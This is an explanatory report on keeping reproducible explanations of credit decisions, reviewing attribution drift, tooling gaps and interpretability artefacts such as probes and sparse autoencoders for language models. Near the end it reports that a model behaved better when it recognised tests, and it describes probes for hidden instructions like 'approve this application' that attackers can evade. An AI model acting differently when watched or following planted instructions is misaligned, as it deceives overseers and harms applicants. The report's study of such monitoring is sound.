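This catches a complete reversal, but a smaller change can matter as much to an applicant. If only SAT score and grade average swapped places, the model's most important feature would have changed, but the score would be 0.93 and there would be no alert. The score also uses only the order of the live attributions and ignores their sizes. If they were 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the score would still be 1, even though class rank had become almost ten times as important.

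A ranking can also fail to show a change in the direction of a feature's effect, because overall importance is usually the average size of the feature's contributions, regardless of sign. If the coefficient is 40 and the average debt ratio is 0.3, an applicant with a ratio of 0.25 gets −2 points and one with 0.35 gets +2. If typical applicants moved from the lower ratio to the higher one, debt would go from helping most of them to hurting them, but its importance would stay at 2. Retraining could likewise reverse the sign of a coefficient without affecting the ranking. A lender should therefore also track the average signed contribution and how often each feature appears among the main reasons for refusal.

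After an alert, someone still has to find the cause. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the log entry contains the overall score but doesn't name the features whose attributions changed. The team also needs a new baseline whenever it changes the model or the explainer. Otherwise, an alert could come from any of the three causes.

### An "explainability debt" score

Amazon's tool measures whether explanations have changed, which is different from whether they are good enough. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes measuring the second with an "explainability debt" score, the share of decisions for which no available explanation is good enough. Each explanation gets a quality rating,

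Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × stability.

- **Confidence** is the share of the variation in predictions that the top eight SHAP features account for.
- **Consistency** is how closely the SHAP and LIME rankings agree.
- **Stability** is how similar the explanations for similar decisions are from one week to the next.

A decision adds to the debt if its best explanation is rated below 0.75. If 115 of 500 sampled decisions add to the debt, the score is 115 / 500 = 0.23.

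Pathak applied this to a fraud-detection network that processed 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. The score rose from 0.11 in the first week to 0.23 in week 52, when auditors arrived, while accuracy stayed the same. Pathak says the problem was predictable six months earlier, because a trend line fitted in week 26 rose by 0.008 a week and would reach the limit of 0.25 in week 50.

These numbers can't all be right. A line that rises by 0.008 a week and reaches 0.25 in week 50 must have started at

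0.25 − 50 × 0.008 = −0.15,

which is impossible for a share of decisions. The published scores actually rose by about 0.0024 a week. At that rate, the score of 0.17 in week 26 would have reached the limit in about week 59. The audit score of 0.23 was also still below the limit, although Pathak treats the audit as confirming the predicted breach.

Another headline result has a similar problem. Pathak attributes 0.18 of the 0.23 to transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the total. If the score is a share of all decisions, these transactions could contribute at most 0.12, even if none of them had a good explanation. The weekly sample deliberately included extra large transactions, which would raise their contribution, but the figures would still be inconsistent. Large transactions should have made up about 47% of the sample, and Pathak reports that 62% of them fell short, so they alone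 would contribute 0.29, more than the entire reported score.

The rating is also questionable. SHAP and LIME can agree and both be unfaithful to the model, for instance because both test it on unrealistic combinations of features. An explanation can also pass when the two methods disagree badly. One with 0.95 for confidence and stability but only 0.3 for consistency gets a passing score of 0.755, even though SHAP and LIME rank about a third of the feature pairs in opposite orders. The stability term can lower an explanation's score for correctly reflecting changes in a retrained model.

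*TRACE* is weak evidence that explanations deteriorate at a predictable rate, because it is a case study of one system by a single author, who has applied for a patent on parts of the method. Its suggestion to track explanations over time, and separately for high-stakes decisions, is still sensible. A lender could start with simpler measures, such as the share of refusals with an incomplete record and the share whose contributions don't add up to the model's score. The lender can check both exactly without deciding how good an explanation must be.

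## What current tools and prototype pipelines store

A lender's software partly determines how complete its records are. A full record of one explanation covers the model, the applicant's input, the preprocessing, the explainer, the background data, the random seed, the output, the time and the recipient. Current tools save some of these and leave the rest to whoever writes the pipeline.

### Saving explanations and explainers in MLflow

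MLflow's `log_explanation` function takes a batch of applications and a function that returns the model's predictions, runs KernelSHAP, and saves three files: the base values, the SHAP values, and a bar chart of each feature's average impact. It doesn't save the applications, the background rows it condenses from them, the version of SHAP, or a random seed.

The SHAP values go into an array of numbers without labels, with a row for each application and a column for each feature. An analyst who opens the array eighteen months later needs to know which row belonged to the applicant and which column was debt. In an example in MLflow's documentation, the code uses eight features but the array printed below it has four columns, and a reader can't tell from the array which four features it covers. The mismatch is probably there because someone updated the code and not the output.

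The `log_explainer` function saves the explainer and a list of the software packages it needs. By default, MLflow works out the list from the packages in use, but a developer can also write it by hand. One such list in the documentation includes "shap" with no version number, so anyone who rebuilt the environment from it would get whichever release of SHAP was current. The documentation doesn't state whether the saved file includes the background rows, so a lender should reload an explainer and check for them before relying on it.

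The lender then has to connect each explainer to its model. The sample code in MLflow's developer guide *SHAP Integration* registers the two separately and links them with tags. For a model called "personal-loan-default", each new model version would have a tag naming "personal-loan-default_explainer", and each explainer would have a tag naming "personal-loan-default". Neither tag includes a version number. If the lender had registered no explainer for three of the first eleven model versions, explainer version 9 would belong to model version 12, but the tags wouldn't show that. An analyst could still match the two if they came from the same run, because the registry links each version to its run. Adding the version number to the tag would be simpler, and the sample code already has that number in a variable.

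The guide recommends its SHAP tools for "audit trails requiring detailed decision explanations", but its sample code for live systems can't yet support such a trail. The function for explaining large batches returns random numbers as a placeholder, and it logs how many batches it processed but not the explanations. Another function, which checks whether feature importance has changed, compares the current values with random ones. The guide labels both functions as demonstrations, but a developer who copied the second without replacing the random values would get meaningless alerts.

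For datasets of 50,000 rows or more, the guide's suggested settings turn off logging for individual explanations. That is reasonable when a developer only wants to compare two models, but it would be a poor choice for a lender that needs to keep the reasons for each refusal.

### Computing explanations on request

Snowflake, a cloud data platform, attaches the explainer to the model. According to Snowflake's *Model Explainability*, developers can supply up to 1,000 rows of background data when they register a model. That version of the model then has an `explain` method, which uses the SHAP library to return Shapley values for any application. The method supports XGBoost, scikit-learn and two other libraries of tree-based models. Registered versions can't change, so an analyst who calls the method on version 12 next year should get values computed from the same trees and background rows.

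This is a problem if the lender registered version 12 without explanations. The developer has to load the model in exactly the same software environment and register it again, perhaps as version 13. The decision log will still list version 12, but only version 13 can generate an explanation of the decision, so the lender needs a note that the two versions contain the same model.

Snowflake also lets developers leave out the background data for some tree-based models, which probably switches TreeSHAP from the interventional version to the path-dependent one. The method has the same name in both cases, so a record containing only "Snowflake explain" isn't enough to identify the calculation.

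Snowflake returns the Shapley values to the caller, who has to save them. A lender can call the method from SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and get each applicant's figures and Shapley values side by side. Saving that result as a table, along with the model version and the time, would produce most of a record in one step.

KServe, an open-source system for running models as web services, can also explain predictions on request. KServe's *TrustyAI explainer* describes an add-on that returns both a LIME and a SHAP explanation. In its example, dated August 2024, a random forest predicts the median house value in a Californian district. The response contains the time, the two sets of scores and the average prediction for the background data. It doesn't repeat the model's prediction, but a reader can recover it by adding the SHAP contributions, which total −$13,973, to the average:

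$305,657 − $13,973 = $291,684.

This matches the prediction that the model returned separately.

The LIME and SHAP explanations in the same response disagree. LIME gives its two highest scores to the district's population and the age of its houses, while SHAP gives both exactly zero. SHAP's largest contribution, −$22,147, goes to the average number of people per household, which LIME scores close to zero. If a lender used the add-on with its default settings, the reasons it gave an applicant could depend on whether it read the LIME or the SHAP half of the response.

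The response would also be hard to reproduce because it omits the versions of the model and the explainer and labels the features "inputs-0" to "inputs-7". The example configuration specifies the "latest" version of the explainer, so a restart could load a different version even if nobody edited the configuration. A lender can avoid this by specifying a fixed version.

The background data are a bigger problem because they change as people use the service. The explainer keeps a queue of past inputs and fills any gaps with artificial rows based on the data it has received. As more applications arrive, real rows replace most of the artificial ones. An applicant could therefore get different reasons from the same model on Monday and on Friday. The response includes only the average prediction for the queue, so the lender would have to save the rows separately.

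### Azure explains a copy of the model

Microsoft's cloud service Azure Machine Learning now offers explanations through the Responsible AI dashboard, a set of charts for examining a model. According to Microsoft, the dashboard trains a LightGBM boosted-tree model to imitate the original, then runs SHAP's tree explainer on the copy. This works with any type of model, since training the copy requires only the original's predictions.

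The SHAP values add up to the copy's score, which may differ from the original's. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 30%. The original model gives an applicant 32%, and the copy gives 28%. The lender would refuse the applicant, but the dashboard would break down the copy's score, which is low enough for approval. Even if the two scores agreed, the copy might have used different features.

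Microsoft describes such copies as "intrinsically interpretable". This overstates their interpretability, since the dashboard relies on SHAP to explain them. A lender that uses XGBoost does not need this approach, because it can run TreeSHAP directly on its model.

Microsoft says the dashboard can show, for example, why a loan was rejected, and lists regulatory audits among its uses. An auditor could use it to see broadly what a model relies on. For a refusal notice, the lender would at least have to keep the copy of the model and record how closely it matched the original for that applicant. The dashboard also has a component for counterfactual analysis, which would better answer an applicant's question, provided the lender checked the results on the original model.

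### When a provider withdraws an explainer

An earlier version of Azure's tools came closer to what a lender needs. Microsoft's *Use the Python interpretability package to explain ML models & predictions (preview)* showed developers how to store explanations in a training run's history and how to deploy an explainer beside a live model. Those instructions applied to version 1 of Azure's development kit, which Microsoft stopped supporting on June 30, 2026, according to *Azure ML*, a notice from Board to users of its business-planning software.

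Microsoft had already removed Azure's page of model explanations. In March 2025, a user asked about the missing charts in Smith (2025), *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*. A Microsoft moderator replied that the company had announced the change 18 months earlier and retired the feature that month, and recommended the dashboard instead. The user had relied on Azure for years and apparently missed the announcement.

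Google Cloud deprecated its explanation service, Vertex Explainable AI, on March 16, 2026. It has stopped adding features and will shut the service down on March 16, 2027. Google suggests the software libraries SHAP and LIME as alternatives. Both are free, but the lender would have to run them and store the results itself.

The shutdown affects decisions the lender has already made. If an applicant was refused after mid-September 2025, a letter sent eighteen months later would arrive after the shutdown. The lender could still show the explanation if it had saved a copy, but it couldn't rerun Google's explainer to check the numbers. Before March, it should export its saved explanations and settings and compare them with SHAP's results for the same cases.

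A provider may also delete the models. When Google closed its Legacy AI Platform Prediction service in April 2025, it deleted all the models on it and their metadata. Any customer without copies could no longer explain those models' decisions. This is a good reason to keep the artefacts needed to explain old decisions outside the service that runs the current model.

### Alibi Explain's licence and new owner

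Open-source software protects a lender better because the lender can keep a copy, but the licence terms for later versions may change. *Alibi Explain* introduced a free Python library that gives many explanation methods the same interface. Its developer, the British company Seldon, first released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. On January 22, 2024, Seldon (2024) announced a more restrictive licence for future versions, which companies could test for free but would have to pay to use in production.

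The restriction starts with version 0.9.5, and Seldon's *Licensing FAQs* make an exception for non-profit educational institutions. Each version returns to the Apache licence four years after its release, which for 0.9.5 will be January 2028. The FAQ page has only placeholder text under its question about copies obtained before the change, but the Apache licence grants permanent rights. A lender that explained its decisions with version 0.9.4 can therefore keep using that version to reproduce those explanations.

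Development has also slowed. Seldon's *Releases* (2024) lists version 0.9.6, from April 18, 2024, as the latest, and no newer version had appeared two years later. Version 0.9.5 raised the library's upper limit on SHAP versions to 0.44, and the notes for 0.9.6 mention no further increase. SHAP has since reached 0.52. A lender using Alibi Explain would probably have to do without the newer SHAP releases and their bug fixes.

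In June 2026, TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, bought Seldon for an undisclosed price (SiliconANGLE, *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI*, 2026). In *TrueFoundry + Seldon* (Bajaj, 2026), TrueFoundry's chief executive described the deal more narrowly, as the purchase of Seldon's "business and customers", and expects those customers to adopt TrueFoundry's platform. TrueFoundry (2026) lists Alibi Explain among the products that Seldon brings, but its announcement doesn't mention the licence or plans for a new version, so a lender that depends on the library should ask about both.

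### Two designs for a fuller record

Researchers have designed pipelines that would store more than these products do. The earliest of the three examples comes from EXPLAIN, a European project for heavy industry and manufacturing that Faubel and colleagues described in 2023. They collected requirements through interviews and a workshop with industrial partners. In a paper mill, for instance, sensors measure the vibration of rotating machinery, and a model recommends maintenance, which operators can accept or reject. An operator who disagrees may want to know why the model recommended the work.

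In the project's list, a system must track which explainers were used with each model, keep the explanations for different combinations of model and data, and record the preprocessing. It *should* also track the data behind each explanation, including any expert knowledge that went into it. Background data therefore rank as less important, although they can also change the reasons an explanation gives.

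The architecture has eight components, ranging from data management to user feedback. Two would be especially useful to a lender: the model registry, which stores versions of explainers as well as models, and the serving component, which logs the inputs and outputs of both. Faubel and colleagues also want the system to monitor explanations in use, for example by testing whether slightly changing the input produces a very different explanation.

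When the paper was written, the partners had built only parts of this design. A public version from the University of Hildesheim used MLflow to store explanations and ordinary code repositories to keep versions of the explanation methods. Its feedback component was still a prototype, and users couldn't yet comment on an explanation. The requirements remain a useful checklist, but the paper doesn't test whether a system that met them could reproduce an old explanation.

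Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, propose a more general design for systems in which people explore explanations interactively. They want such systems to be scalable, traceable, adaptable and responsive, and divide the work among five components. Suppose a loan officer wants to know why an applicant's score differs between two versions of a model:

1. The **explanation interface** turns the officer's click into a request.
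2. **Orchestration and governance** checks that the officer may see the case, logs the request and passes it on.
3. **Explanation services** run the explainer.
4. **Model services** supply the two versions of the model.
5. **Data services** supply the applicant's figures and the background data, then store the new explanation with a record of how the system produced it.

This design records the recipient, a task the commercial tools leave to the lender. It also stores versions of the reference data so that an auditor can reconstruct an earlier explanation exactly.

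Labarta and colleagues have built one system on this plan, called SemanticLens, for exploring image models. A user can type "pasta" to find the parts of a neural network that respond to pictures of it. The user can also strengthen or weaken one of these parts and see how the prediction changes:

new activation = old activation × (1 + m),

where m is between −1 and 1. In one example, a photograph of a melanoma had the word "regular" on it, and the model misclassified it. The user set m to −1 for a component that responded to text, which switched that component off, and the prediction changed to melanoma. A record of this session would have to include the user's change. Otherwise, someone reading it later might think the original model had recognised the cancer.

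The published code for a search in SemanticLens stores less than the design describes. The request contains the search words, an identifier for the network being searched, and the name of the second model that interprets the words. The response contains the search words and a score for each matching component. Neither has a field for the time or the user. The response also doesn't identify the network, so if someone saved only the response, nobody could tell later which network it described.

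Other parts of SemanticLens might log these details, but Labarta and colleagues describe the message format itself as the system's orchestration and governance. They list better audit logging as future work. They also say they have tested the design in only one system and haven't measured its four intended qualities. The design is a good plan for a lender's engineers to adapt, but there is no evidence yet that it makes explanations easier to reproduce.

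### A pipeline that versions SHAP and LIME results

In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) came closer to a working pipeline. They predicted heart disease and stored SHAP and LIME results in MLflow with each version of the model. They also saved the preprocessing settings, which many pipelines omit, such as the minimum and maximum used to scale each feature.

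The pipeline automatically blocks a release if either of two measures is above 0.05. The first, demographic parity difference (DPD), is the gap between the shares of men and women the model predicts to have heart disease. The second, equalised odds (EO), is the larger of two gaps between men and women, one in how often the model correctly identifies sick patients and the other in how often it wrongly flags healthy ones.

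The main dataset, from Cleveland, has 303 patients. The first XGBoost model failed the DPD test, so the team gave more weight in training to patients whose sex was less common among people with the same diagnosis. The team then ran the pipeline on a Kaggle dataset of 70,000 people:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | DPD | EO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | XGBoost, before reweighting | 88% | 0.31 | 0.00 |
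| Cleveland | XGBoost, after reweighting | 86% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Cleveland | Logistic regression | 82% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Kaggle | XGBoost | 73.5% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Kaggle | Random forest | 71.2% | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Kaggle | Logistic regression | 62.7% | 0.011 | 0.034 |

The model reached an average AUC of 0.89 on a third dataset, Statlog, which has 270 patients. Hossain and colleagues give no fairness results for Statlog.

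These results show that a pipeline can enforce a fairness limit, but not that it can enforce a standard for explanations. Hossain and colleagues write that they turned both fairness and explanations into "operational gates", but the release rules they state test only DPD and EO, so a model with a missing or corrupted SHAP file could pass. A simple added check could block a release when files are incomplete or when SHAP values don't sum to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline.

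The evidence from "production" is also weaker than it sounds, because the team monitored drift in a 30-day simulation. They used a statistic that measures the largest gap between the old and new distributions of the data. The statistic stayed below the limit of 0.20, so the simulation did not test how the pipeline responds to an alert. The abstract reports a DPD of at most 0.05 in production, but the results section gives 0.07 and calls it compliant, even though the release limit is 0.05.

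It is also unclear how long the explanations take to compute. One table lists 125 milliseconds for SHAP on the first Cleveland model, using a sample of 300 cases, and another lists 125 seconds for the pipeline's SHAP step. If both figures refer to 300 cases, explaining 50,000 decisions would take either 21 seconds or almost six hours.

Ten doctors also rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave global SHAP charts 4.5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. They saw SHAP charts for individual patients too, which are the closest equivalent to an explanation of one loan decision, but the paper reports no rating for those. The ratings measure how useful the doctors found the explanations, not whether the explanations improved their decisions.

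One doctor liked the counterfactuals because they showed what a patient could change. Using them this way is risky because a prediction that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce the risk doesn't show that treatment would do so.

### Tools and fields compared

Whichever tool it uses, a lender will probably have to put together its own record of each decision, including the explainer's seed. None of these tools or designs specifies a field for the seed.

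In the table, "saved" means the tool can store the item with its standard functions, and "returned" means the caller receives the item and has to save it. "Add" means the developer can store the item but has to set this up separately. "Planned" means the item is part of a design that may not exist as working software, and a dash means the published description doesn't provide for the item.

| Tool or design | Model version | Input | Preprocessing | Explainer | Background data | Explanation | Time | Recipient |
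|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Add | Add | Add | Saved | Add | Saved | Saved for the run | Add |
| Snowflake | Saved | Add | Only if part of the model | Saved | Saved if supplied | Returned | Add | Add |
| KServe | – | – | – | "Latest" in the example | Changes with use | Returned | Returned | – |
| Microsoft's Azure dashboard | – | – | – | SHAP on a copy of the model | – | Shown in charts | – | – |
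| EXPLAIN (Faubel and colleagues) | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned | Planned, lower priority | Planned; partly built | – | – |
| X-SYS (Labarta and colleagues) | Planned | Planned | – | Planned | Planned | Planned; partly built | Planned | Planned |
| Hossain and colleagues | Saved | – | Saved | – | – | Saved with the model | Saved for the run | – |

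## Interpretability artefacts for large language models

The tools compared above mostly store one number per feature, which suits a loan model with named columns. This format works poorly for a large language model, which a lender might also use, for example to read applicants' letters explaining missed payments.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer by predicting one token at a time. If the letter and instructions have 2,000 tokens and the answer has 300, an explainer that scores every input token for each prediction would produce 600,000 attributions for the original text alone. A team would struggle to average these over a month's letters because the 412th token could be "salary" in one letter and "the" in the next, whereas the third column of a loan application might always hold debt. An explainer that deletes words to measure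 their effect also tests the model on broken sentences, much as KernelSHAP tests a model on impossible applicants.

Many researchers therefore study the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model processes text in layers. After each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, every token has 4,096 activations. Researchers store both the tools for reading these numbers and the results.

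### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, usually a linear classifier that detects one property of the text from the activations at one layer. A lender could train one on a few hundred labelled letters to spot hidden instructions to the model, such as "approve this application". The probe's score for a letter is

score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) averages the activations over a prompt's last eight tokens and standardises them before computing the score. A stored probe therefore needs those settings as well as its weights, its layer and the score that triggers an alarm.

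A probe can respond to something other than what it was trained to detect. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests, but they also flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A probe finds only the property its developer chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labelled examples, to split activations into more readable parts called features. (These are patterns inside the model, unlike the input features of a loan model.) McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the two steps as

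f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list f, in which the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder uses the remaining entries to rebuild the activations as x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for each non-zero entry in f, much as CORELS adds a penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, a reconstruction with 50 active features and an error of 0.30 has a total loss of 0.80. One with 60 features and an error of 0.22 has a total loss of 0.82, so training would favour the first. Earlier SAEs penalised the total size of the entries instead of the number of non-zero entries, and McDougall and colleagues mostly used a variant designed to reach a chosen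 number of active features.

An SAE's features come without names, so researchers usually collect passages that activate a feature and ask another language model to describe what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, shows two labels for feature 2146 in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. One is about mentions of "source", particularly in connection with files and data. The other is about the word "source" and contexts related to sourcing information. A label is therefore a separate artefact from the SAE, and its record should include the model and method that produced it.

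McDougall and colleagues test a feature's label by asking a model to use it to predict which passages activate the feature. A good score shows that the label fits the passages, but not that the feature reflects anything the language model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores can't be used to distinguish a trained model from a random one.

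### Attribution graphs

An SAE shows which features are active at one layer but not how they led to the answer. To trace how they did, researchers train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but is trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's computing steps rather than its own input. If researchers hold the model's attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features become linear, so a program can calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones.

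An attribution graph shows these contributions for a single prompt, so it is a local explanation. The program first removes features that hardly affected a chosen output token. A record of the graph needs to include the prompt, the output token, the transcoder versions and the rule for removing features.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the graphs don't fully explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. They also note that connections calculated across all prompts are noisy, so analysts need a new graph for each prompt. A lender therefore can't make one graph when it releases a model and use it to explain every letter.

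### Do probes survive a model update?

Researchers train each probe or SAE on activations from one checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights, and usually from one layer, so even a small model can have hundreds of them. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, and Google trained SAEs at three places in each, in two sizes and at two levels of sparsity. That makes 312 SAEs, not counting those for the chat version. If every model update made them useless, few teams could keep replacing them.

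Probes often transfer to a model's successors better than one might expect. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which developers train further to make chat models, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating safe prompts from unsafe ones had rotated by 17–35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. A probe's score doesn't change when activations move at right angles to its weights, so a large change in the activations may barely affect it.

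How well a probe works across checkpoints also depends on which tokens it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that authorship probes usually transferred between the base and final checkpoints with little loss at the tokens of the text itself, but at the last token before the answer, even probes trained on the final model often performed worse than those trained on the base model. The probe's design also affects how well it works across checkpoints. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one design for predicting whether a model would answer correctly kept an AUC of about 0.75 on later checkpoints, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

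Moving a probe to an unrelated model requires first aligning the two models' activations. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) did this by running 600 ordinary sentences through both models and calculating the best-fitting rotation. On several tasks that depend only on the prompt, the moved probes kept 94–99.5% of the advantage over guessing (AUC above 0.5) achieved by a probe trained on the new model. But when the probe had to predict whether the new model would change its answer to agree with the user, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62, a loss of more than 60% of that advantage.

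A lender's probe for hidden instructions might therefore still work after an update, while a probe for whether the model will obey them probably wouldn't. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the labelled examples are available, since it takes few resources. The lender should keep those examples because they will still be useful when any particular probe stops working.

### SAEs after fine-tuning

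Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example to turn a base model into a chat model. Researchers often measure how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained before fine-tuning still works afterwards by the share of variation in the activations that it fails to reconstruct. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

SAEs usually transfer by this kind of measure. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. They had to exclude the unusually large activations, less than 1% of the total, which the base model's SAE reconstructed badly. Transfer failed altogether on the first version of Gemma 2B, apparently because the weights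 of its base and chat versions were unusually different.

Later experiments found both small and large losses:

- **Chat training:** Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested six models and found that base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7–8% worse. New text accounted for about 5%, and the change of model for the rest.
- **Pruning:** *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B. The unexplained share rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with one method, but to 0.077 with a cruder one that removes the smallest weights.
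- **Fine-tuning an image-text model:** In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), the unexplained share exceeded 1 after standard fine-tuning, so the old SAE was worse than useless.

Reconstruction can be good even when the base and chat models activate different features. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13–17% of tokens whose activations differed most between the two models. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Each token had 100 active features in each model, so the two shared roughly 18 to 67. The team also listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in each version of Gemma 2 2B, and only five features appeared on both lists.

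Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar contrast after training Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples. On a scale where 1 means no change in direction, the raw activations scored at least 0.96 at every layer tested. The SAE's features scored as low as 0.557 at layer 22, although the paper's introduction gives 0.509. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used one SAE to track a model during reinforcement learning. About 28% of the SAE's active features changed, while the share of variation it left unexplained rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. Because the SAE missed about half the variation from the start, it is poorly suited to judging what stayed the same.

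Layers near the output seem to change most. In Chopra's experiment, features at layer 7 still scored 0.874 when those at layer 22 had fallen to 0.557. The last layers also drifted most in the reward-training experiment. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a language model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and found that SAEs trained on the base model worked on the fine-tuned version except at the deepest layer.

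A provider can often repair an SAE with little additional training. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned their Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens and got results comparable to a new one trained on 800 million. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses another option, the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both versions of a model. A crosscoder makes changes between the versions easier to trace, but it is itself an artefact that depends on two checkpoints.

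### Versioning when a provider updates a model

These results suggest that a provider should treat each probe, SAE and set of labels as untested on a new checkpoint. It could run a fixed set of prompts through the old and new checkpoints and compare the reconstruction error and active features at each layer. Checking only the error would miss most of the change that Galichin and colleagues found. The labels need a separate check, because a feature can start to activate on different text while its label stays the same.

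Alarm thresholds need checking too. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set on harmless prompts from one source produced too many false alarms on prompts from another. They recommend setting it on harmless examples of the traffic the probe will monitor.

As with a loan model, explaining an old output requires the old checkpoint. If the lender can use the model only through a provider's service, it probably has neither the weights nor the activations. It would have to get the provider to commit to keeping the checkpoint and its tools, or run a model whose weights it can download.

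### Public collections and their records

Few organisations train SAEs from scratch for every model, so public collections serve as a shared source. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December. It covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and includes transcoders and tools for the chat versions. McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs by fine-tuning the base models' SAEs on conversations.

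The sparse autoencoder (SAE) files are in folders named after the part of the model they read, and each has a configuration file. The published descriptions aren't always reliable. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page covers SAEs for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, but its example describes them as trained on the 270-million-parameter base model. This is probably a copying mistake, but anyone who followed the example would load the wrong model.

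Neuronpedia holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data from many research groups, including data from Gemma Scope 2. Its records vary in detail, for example between the pages for feature 2146 from Gemma 2 9B and feature 10561 from Gemma 3 12B.

| Information shown | Gemma 2 9B feature | Gemma 3 12B feature |
|---|---|---|
| Label, labelling method and labelling model | Yes | Yes |
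| Path to the SAE, including its layer | Yes | Yes |
| Text used to find examples | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens | 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens |
| SAE type, training text and context length | Yes | "No Configuration Found" |
| Exact revision or hash of the language model | No | No |
| Random seed | No | No |

The missing revision is the most serious gap, since a name such as "Gemma-3-12B", like the alias "champion", doesn't identify a specific version of the model. The gap can start during training. *Training SAEs*, a guide to the SAELens software library, identifies the language model by name, alongside the layer and training text. The metadata for *openwebtext-gemma-1024-cl*, a dataset prepared for training SAEs, show that the text was shuffled, but the seed field is empty.

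Two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn different features, so an analyst couldn't rebuild an SAE exactly from its settings. This matters less if the trained SAE was saved, because the analyst can then run it with the model and the text to recompute the active features without knowing the seed.

Collections also differ in which activations their SAEs are meant to handle. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both versions of Gemma Scope exclude start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. Qwen Scope, a similar collection for Qwen models, filters out large activations but doesn't specify the exact threshold. Without that threshold, a team that finds a poor reconstruction after an update can't tell whether the SAE has failed or was never meant to cover that token.

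Neuronpedia lets users generate new labels, and some existing labels have no quality score. Anyone who relies on a label should therefore save a dated copy. According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, all the data is available through an API, but complete downloads are available for only some SAEs.

### Use in live systems and release assessments

Companies have started using these tools outside the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its findings informed the use of probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that, before release, researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Its good behaviour in testing may therefore have depended partly on recognising the tests.

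Probes suit live systems because they take almost no time to run. Alpman and Altun measured 0.0037 milliseconds for a probe, compared with 158 milliseconds for a separate text classifier. But their transferred probes were much less accurate on documents of 4,000 tokens, with an AUC of 0.72–0.76. When an attacker could try 20 different endings for a malicious prompt, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1% caught only half the attacks.

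Both company examples concern the model's safety, not the reasons for a decision about one person. If a probe flags an applicant's letter, a loan officer learns that the letter resembles those labelled as suspicious, but not which sentence triggered the flag.

### Building a readable language model

All these tools are post hoc. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead tried to train a language model whose weights people could follow. In an ordinary model, each internal unit connects to thousands of others and may take part in many unrelated tasks.

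Researchers trained small models on Python code. After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. It gradually reduced the number it kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each unit then had only a few connections.

To see whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. Removing only the circuit's units badly damaged performance, so the model was using them.

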